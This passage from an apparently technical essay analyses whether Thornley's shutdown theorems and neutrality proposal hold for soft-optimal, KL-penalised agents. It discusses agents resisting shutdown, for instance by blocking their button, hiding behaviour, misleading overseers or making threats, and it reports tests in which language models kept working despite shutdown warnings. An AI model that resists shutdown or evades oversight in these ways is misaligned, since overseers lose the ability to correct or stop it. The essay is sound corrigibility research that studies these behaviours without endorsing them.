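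None of these tests appears to include a sweetening, so they can't distinguish a preference gap from a penalty or an inherited split. An experimenter with access to a model's probabilities could run the slope test, averaging over both orders of presentation. Running the same test on the reference model would show how much of the response came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning.

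### Evidence for a penalty

Each source of randomness responds to a different intervention.

| Source | What to do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Retrain to convergence with α doubled | The log-odds added by reward halve |
| Inherited spread | Examine the reference policy | Equally good answers already have the same odds |
| Unfinished optimisation | Train for longer | Better answers keep gaining |
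| Output layer | Train for a long time with no penalty | Worse actions become rarer but never impossible |
| Sampling temperature | Change T | All log-odds are proportional to 1/T |

The best evidence that a trained model's randomness comes from a KL penalty would be that its probabilities match those implied by the training code. At T = 1, for every pair of responses, the model's log-odds minus the reference's should equal the difference in reward divided by α. This should still hold after further training with the same reference.

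The model that gives 0.7 and 0.1 to the correct answers and 0.2 to the wrong one fails this test. Training added 1.76 to the log-odds of the first correct answer over the wrong one, whereas α = 0.1 predicts an increase of 10. An α of about 0.57 would explain the 1.76, but no α can explain the 1.54 that training added to the log-odds of the first correct answer over the second, because both earn the same reward.

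## Do the shutdown theorems apply to soft-optimal agents?

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about why it is hard to build a capable agent that neither resists nor seeks shutdown. The theorems concern agents that reliably act on their preferences. A soft-optimal agent puts a definite value on staying switched on, but acts on that value only with some probability.

### Where completeness enters

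The simplest argument compares a short trajectory that ends in early shutdown with two long ones, one of which the agent prefers to the other. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between the short trajectory and at most one of the long ones. If it is indifferent between the short trajectory and the worse long one, it must prefer the better long one to the short one, which gives it a reason to delay shutdown. If it is indifferent between the short trajectory and the better long one, it must prefer the short one to the worse long one, which gives it a reason to hasten shutdown.

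Thornley's Second Theorem extends the argument to any number of options. His example is an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer when the trajectories are equally long. If it can discover 0 to 5 facts on either a short or a long trajectory, there are 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30.

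The Third Theorem also considers the agent's patience. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. Thornley shows that, on mild assumptions, it will also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to prevent shutdown.

Both of these theorems assume completeness, but the First Theorem does not. It predicts that an agent will reliably try to prevent its button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the pressing if it prefers the button pressed. An agent with a preference gap between the two outcomes prefers neither, so the theorem doesn't predict what it will do.

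A soft-optimal agent's soft values are complete, but a large α can make its choices look almost neutral about shutdown. It does so only by making the agent's choices about facts equally random. Suppose each fact is worth 1 on a trajectory of any length, α = 1 and the reference policy is even. Suppose also that an observer counts a choice as a preference only if the agent makes it at least 99% of the time. Among the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, the observer would find a preference in just 2, those with five facts on one side and none on the other. Among the 15 pairs of short trajectories, the observer would find only one.

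### The conditions of the First Theorem

The First Theorem concerns a state where the agent can choose Leave, Prevent or Cause. Humans press the button with probability g if it chooses Leave, a lower probability f if it chooses Prevent, and a higher probability h if it chooses Cause. The actions make no other difference to what happens later.

Thorstad (2026) restates the theorem's six conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, using the name "menu-independence" for one and "monotonicity" for a slightly weaker form of another.

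| Condition | What it requires | Does a soft-optimal agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence (menu-independence) | The other available options don't affect the preference between two lotteries | Yes, if soft Q-values give the preferences |
| Transitivity | Anything at least as good as Y is at least as good as whatever Y is at least as good as | Yes |
| Better Chances (monotonicity) | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y | For outside chance only |
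| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between tied lotteries makes no difference | For outside chance only |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and uses the prediction to evaluate its present actions | Yes, if the evaluation includes future penalties |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Trajectories tie if they differ only in the choice among Leave, Prevent and Cause | Yes, if the reward ignores that choice and the reference is even |

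The two conditions on chances hold for chance in the environment because soft Q-values are linear in the environment's probabilities. Both conditions, like the independence axiom, fail for the agent's own randomisation. These failures don't affect the proof, which applies the conditions to the chance that humans press the button.

The trouble comes from Thornley's assumption, made before he states the theorem, that an agent never takes an action if it prefers another available one. On his behavioural definition, a soft-optimal agent with an even reference has no preferences between actions, so the theorem is true of it but predicts nothing. If preferring an action means giving it a higher soft Q-value, the agent has preferences but sometimes acts against them.

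With this second meaning, the theorem's "reliably" becomes a matter of odds. Let V(U) be the soft value of the state in which the button stays unpressed, and V(P) the soft value after someone presses it. Without discounting, the soft Q-values of Prevent and Leave differ by (g − f)(V(U) − V(P)), so with an even reference

odds of Prevent over Leave = exp((g − f)(V(U) − V(P))/α).

Suppose f, g and h are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and staying on is worth 5 more than shutting down. With α = 1, the agent chooses Prevent 87% of the time, Leave 12% and Cause 2%. With α = 0.1, it chooses Leave over Prevent only about once in 3,000 choices, even if staying on is worth just 2 more. The theorem's conclusion is therefore nearly right when α is small.

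It is badly wrong when V(U) equals V(P), meaning the agent is indifferent to shutdown. The agent then takes each of the three actions with probability 1/3, so it interferes with the button two-thirds of the time.

### Leave or Block

In an example from Thornley, an agent that values only paperclips must decide whether to block its shutdown button. If it doesn't block the button, it makes 1 paperclip at the first step. It then shuts down with probability 0.9, and otherwise makes 2 more before shutting down. If it blocks the button, it makes nothing at the first step, but its chance of surviving to make the 2 paperclips rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

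Leave yields 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 paperclips on average, and Block yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An agent that maximises expected paperclips always blocks. If we treat the case as a single choice with a uniform reference policy, a soft-optimal agent blocks with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.6/α)). This probability is 0.65 for α = 1 and 0.9975 for α = 0.1.

Thornley wants the agent to compare the options separately for each time it might shut down. If it shuts down early, Leave produces 1 paperclip and Block produces none. If it shuts down late, Leave produces 3 and Block produces 2. Leave is better in both cases, so an agent that satisfies the condition he originally called Timestep Dominance chooses it. It gives no weight to the fact that blocking makes the later shutdown more likely.

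A soft-optimal agent with values of this kind would still sometimes block, because its policy gives every option a positive probability. Suppose its value for each option is the sum of the two totals, 4 for Leave and 2 for Block. With α = 1, it blocks 12% of the time. Even a small probability can matter if the agent has many opportunities. If Block is worth 5α less than Leave, the agent blocks only 0.7% of the time, but over 100 independent opportunities it has about a 50% chance of blocking at least once.

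### What a reference policy changes

When an agent with a KL penalty chooses between resisting and allowing shutdown, its odds of resisting are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(ΔQ/α), where ΔQ is the soft Q-value of resisting minus that of allowing shutdown. The table gives the probability of resisting.

| Reference probability of resisting | ΔQ = α | ΔQ = 5α | ΔQ = 10α | ΔQ = 15α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
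| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.993 | 0.99995 | Almost 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.60 | 0.996 | 0.99997 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.015 | 0.69 | 0.997 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reference policy that resists once in 10,000 choices keeps resistance rare when the agent gains little by resisting, but when the gain reaches 10α, the agent resists 69% of the time. The reference policy has the same effect as an entropy bonus plus a penalty of about 9.2α for resisting, so any gain above that makes resistance more likely than not. If we count this penalty among the agent's preferences, the agent no longer satisfies Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

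Thornley considers training agents to dislike manipulating the button, and his objections apply to the reference policy too. The dislike may be too weak, because the agent may later find an opportunity much more valuable than any it met in training. It may also be too narrow, because training may cover only some of the methods an agent could use, such as hiding its behaviour, misleading its overseers, making threats, building a decoy button or enlisting other agents. Suppose an agent has 100 separate methods, each with a reference probability of 0.0001 and a gain of 10α. Together they have a reference probability of 0.01, and the agent resists 99.6% of the time.

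A reference probability of zero is the only one that rules out resistance no matter how much the agent would gain from it. A neural network with a softmax output never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so developers would have to remove the action in some other way. They can remove a command that disables the off-switch, but it is much harder to remove every sequence of ordinary words that might persuade someone not to use the switch.

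### Neutrality and the conditions it needs

Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a pattern he calls POST. He argues that such agents will be *neutral*, meaning they never accept a loss to shift probability from one length to another. Blocking the button leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip at either length, so a neutral agent never blocks it.

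POST alone doesn't guarantee this. Thornley's argument also needs these conditions:

- The agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to the same set of lengths. He derives this from POST and three further conditions, which he calls Negative Dominance, Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness.
- If the agent lacks a preference among several lotteries, it prefers not to pay to shift probability among them.
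- When it has more than two options, it never picks one that it likes less than another available option, and it chooses at random among the rest.
- Resisting shutdown is costly. For each way of resisting, the agent has a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at some length.

The argument depends mostly on the condition against paying. Thornley supports it partly with the customer who wouldn't bribe an ice cream seller to bias a wheel. He adds that it would be strange to let the wheel decide on Monday, when you could name a flavour, and then pay for better odds on Tuesday. He also expects training to instil the condition. A coffee-fetching agent may choose at random between two identical cups, and its user won't mind. If the agent bribes the barista to make one cup more likely, it wastes the user's money, so training will discourage the bribe. Thornley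 generalises that when a trained agent chooses at random, its user probably doesn't care which option it takes.

That generalisation is doubtful if the randomness comes from a penalty. Developers may add an entropy bonus to help an agent explore, even though they much prefer some actions to others. The agent will also give up value for better odds. Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 0, and chance will deliver A with probability 0.1. The agent can give up 0.1 to raise this probability to 0.9. This trade is worth 0.7 more than declining it, so with an even reference the agent makes it 67% of the time when α = 1 and 99.9% of the time when α = 0.1.

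An agent that satisfies POST can still give something up for better odds. By the behavioural definition, the earlier agent with a bonus only for the entropy of its run's length has exactly the gaps that Thornley wants. Suppose such an agent values paperclips, and its bonus counts randomness from both its own choices and the environment. In Leave or Block, with α = 1, it still blocks the button 72% of the time. This gives the longer trajectory a probability of 0.68, the point at which an equal loss in entropy would offset any further gain in paperclips.

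This agent violates the condition against giving up reward to change the odds of different trajectory lengths, so we need separate evidence that an agent would meet it. The DReST gridworld experiment doesn't provide that evidence, because its agents chose a length directly and never had the option of giving up reward to change the odds.

### Would such agents resist at random?

An agent that chooses at random between lengths might also choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that capable agents in the real world won't choose between definite lengths. The probability of an early shutdown might be 0.01 if the agent resists and 0.99 if it allows shutdown, but each length remains possible either way. Neutrality then applies, and the agent always allows shutdown if resisting has a drawback.

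He argues that a competent agent must see each of its choices as giving every length a positive probability. If it gave some length a probability of exactly zero, no later evidence could change its mind, and it would accept a bet that lost everything at that length and gained nothing otherwise. This is a good reason to expect positive probabilities, but it doesn't show that the agent will be neutral about them, which still depends on the condition against paying. The reply also doesn't help a soft-optimal agent with full support, since that agent sometimes takes the worse of any two actions.

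Thornley acknowledges that an agent can sometimes resist shutdown without giving anything up. For example, it might build a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to obstruct them all by accident.

An agent that resists shutdown and survives can also take its survival as evidence that it is very capable. Suppose it therefore expects to make 10 paperclips at the second step if it blocks and survives, rather than 2. Block is then better than Leave if shutdown comes late, 10 paperclips to 3, but still worse if it comes early. Each option is better at one length, so neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley expects little harm from such cases. Surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so a neutral agent that resists should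 devote very little to it and will probably fail. This argument is plausible, but it depends on how the agent interprets its own success, which designers may find hard to predict.

### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes agents that nobody has asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to stay on, but prefer to shut down once someone asks it to.

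A request could change the agent's choice by changing its beliefs. If humans urgently want to stop the agent, it should think continuing is more likely to do harm. In Leave or Block, suppose a request convinces the agent that surviving to the second step would do harm as bad as losing 5 paperclips. The expected value of Leave falls to 0.7 and that of Block to −2.7. A soft-optimal agent with α = 1 and an even reference then blocks 3% of the time instead of 65%, but only if it cares about the harm.

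The agent may also care about respecting requests for its own sake. It would distinguish between obeying and disobeying a request even if everything else turned out the same, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley doubts that training can make such an attitude strong and general enough. Thorstad replies that we need to train this attitude only if agents would otherwise cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop, and that the difficulty of making an agent always do what we want doesn't show that they would do both.

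Thorstad is right that the theorem can't establish how much agents will care about human requests. The evidence he reviews is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen language models. Between 88% and 95% of the time, the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, continued their task despite a shutdown warning. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad also cites a follow-up in which clearer instructions eliminated resistance in three leading models. None of these tasks involved serious harm, and newer models may behave differently.

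Thorstad also objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In a gridworld, a neutral agent chooses short and long runs equally often, even if the long run offers far more coins. If the best short run collects 1 coin and the best long run collects 100, the agent averages 50.5 coins, and its USEFULNESS score doesn't reflect the loss.

He likens the agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers a similar objection by noting that people who reason this way prefer one of the outcomes they are making less likely. A POST-agent has no such preference between trajectory lengths, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. This defends the agent's consistency, but its user may still care a great deal about how long it keeps working.

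Thornley's own example shows how much money a neutral agent can forgo. An agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and a further $100 if it stays on. Working gives it a 99% chance of staying on, and stealing only 1%. Stealing yields $1 more whether or not the agent stays on, so a neutral agent steals, although working earns $100 on average and stealing only $3. Thornley accepts this recklessness because humans can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft. A soft-optimal agent that values each dollar at 1, with α = 1 and an even reference, would almost always work, because it counts the money it could earn by staying on. That money would also give it a reason to resist shutdown.
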